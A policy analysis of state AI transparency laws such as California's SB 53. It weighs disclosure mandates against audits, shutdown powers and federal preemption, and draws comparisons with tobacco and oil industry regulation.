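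Tobacco companies publicly emphasized doubt about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack, and the companies lobbied against stronger warnings. Energy companies likewise called global warming uncertain in public while modeling it quite accurately in private. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that somebody independent has to check companies' claims.

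Tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products caused harm and hid it, whereas many city agencies had never tested their software and had little to hide. Frontier AI developers resemble the companies in that they run many tests and know the results before anyone else. A disclosure law could therefore get more information from them than New York got from its agencies, but they also have more opportunity to choose which results to publish.

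The comparison with tobacco is harsh, and the group wrote that it wasn't suggesting AI companies had the same motives. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily, which cigarette makers never did. That objection is fair, though even a sincere company can prefer the more flattering of two accurate figures.

The group also described three successes, none of which relied mainly on disclosure. Regulators evaluate pesticides and fine people who misuse them. California's building code limits a step to 7.5 inches high. Carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design. These examples fit New York's experience with audits that had no pass mark, but they fit less well with the report's focus on transparency. The best argument for that focus is that engineers know what makes a staircase safe,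 but nobody yet has an equivalent measurement for a frontier model.

### Disclosure as a first step

That reply is close to the main argument for starting with disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The working group adds that disclosure should cost little at first, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. It also thinks the industry is so far from good practice that it could reveal more without weakening security or exposing trade secrets.

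Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that without the law, developers competing to build stronger models might cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that the law would hold them all to the same standard. Anthropic stood to benefit, since the law required its rivals to do what it already did. But it also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

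The case for starting with disclosure depends on whether stronger rules follow. New York took seven years to go from its Task Force to a law creating a permanent office. California has moved faster. Newsom published recommendations for the next stage on November 18, 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

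SB 53 deserves little of the credit, however. Johnson reports that Newsom convened the experts after the cyberattacks, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach voluntarily. The recommendations are not yet law, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

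### Disclosure without inspection or limits

Critics who want stronger rules think SB 53 was too small a first step. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI argues that the act itself doesn't require a company to reduce a serious risk it finds in a model people are already using. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the act doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

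ARI still calls SB 53 a good first step. Its main worry is that Congress will copy the law and take years to fix it, whereas California's legislature can amend it almost every year. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* similarly complained that enforcement was "more 'trust' than 'verify'" after legislators removed outside audits from the bill. California's newest laws only partly address the lack of audits. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to hire one.

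New York's experience supports these critics more than it supports waiting. The police inspector general had the power to investigate and found gaps that the Task Force could not have found by asking. But the hiring law also shows the risk of setting standards too soon. The calculation the city prescribed can miss bias among the top candidates, and an AI developer could likewise pass a required test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Inspection carries less of this risk than a fixed standard because inspectors can change what they look for.

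### Costs and the case for federal rules

Other critics think states have already gone too far. The trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that the required reports could be expensive to produce and could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

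Expense is a weak objection for companies this large. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.05% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The stronger objection is that unverified reports may be worth little even if they cost little to produce. These critics and ARI largely agree on the facts here, but the critics would drop the reports, while ARI would have them independently checked.

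The case for federal rules is a separate argument, and it is compatible with requiring disclosure. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, R Street analyst Adam Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country and argued that California and New York shouldn't set policy for everyone else. He has a point about democracy, because a developer that changes its model to satisfy California also changes it for Ohioans, who can't vote in California. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules, but it wasn't willing to wait for them.

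So far, laws on frontier models vary less than the number of bills suggests. AEI reports that Illinois, like California and New York, now has a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds growing agreement on the broad approach, though states and countries still differ on definitions and on who is covered.

In the working group's history of tobacco regulation, weaker federal rules overrode states' attempts to respond more firmly to smoking. A national version of SB 53 that barred states from going further could likewise block the independent testing and shutdown powers that California is now considering.
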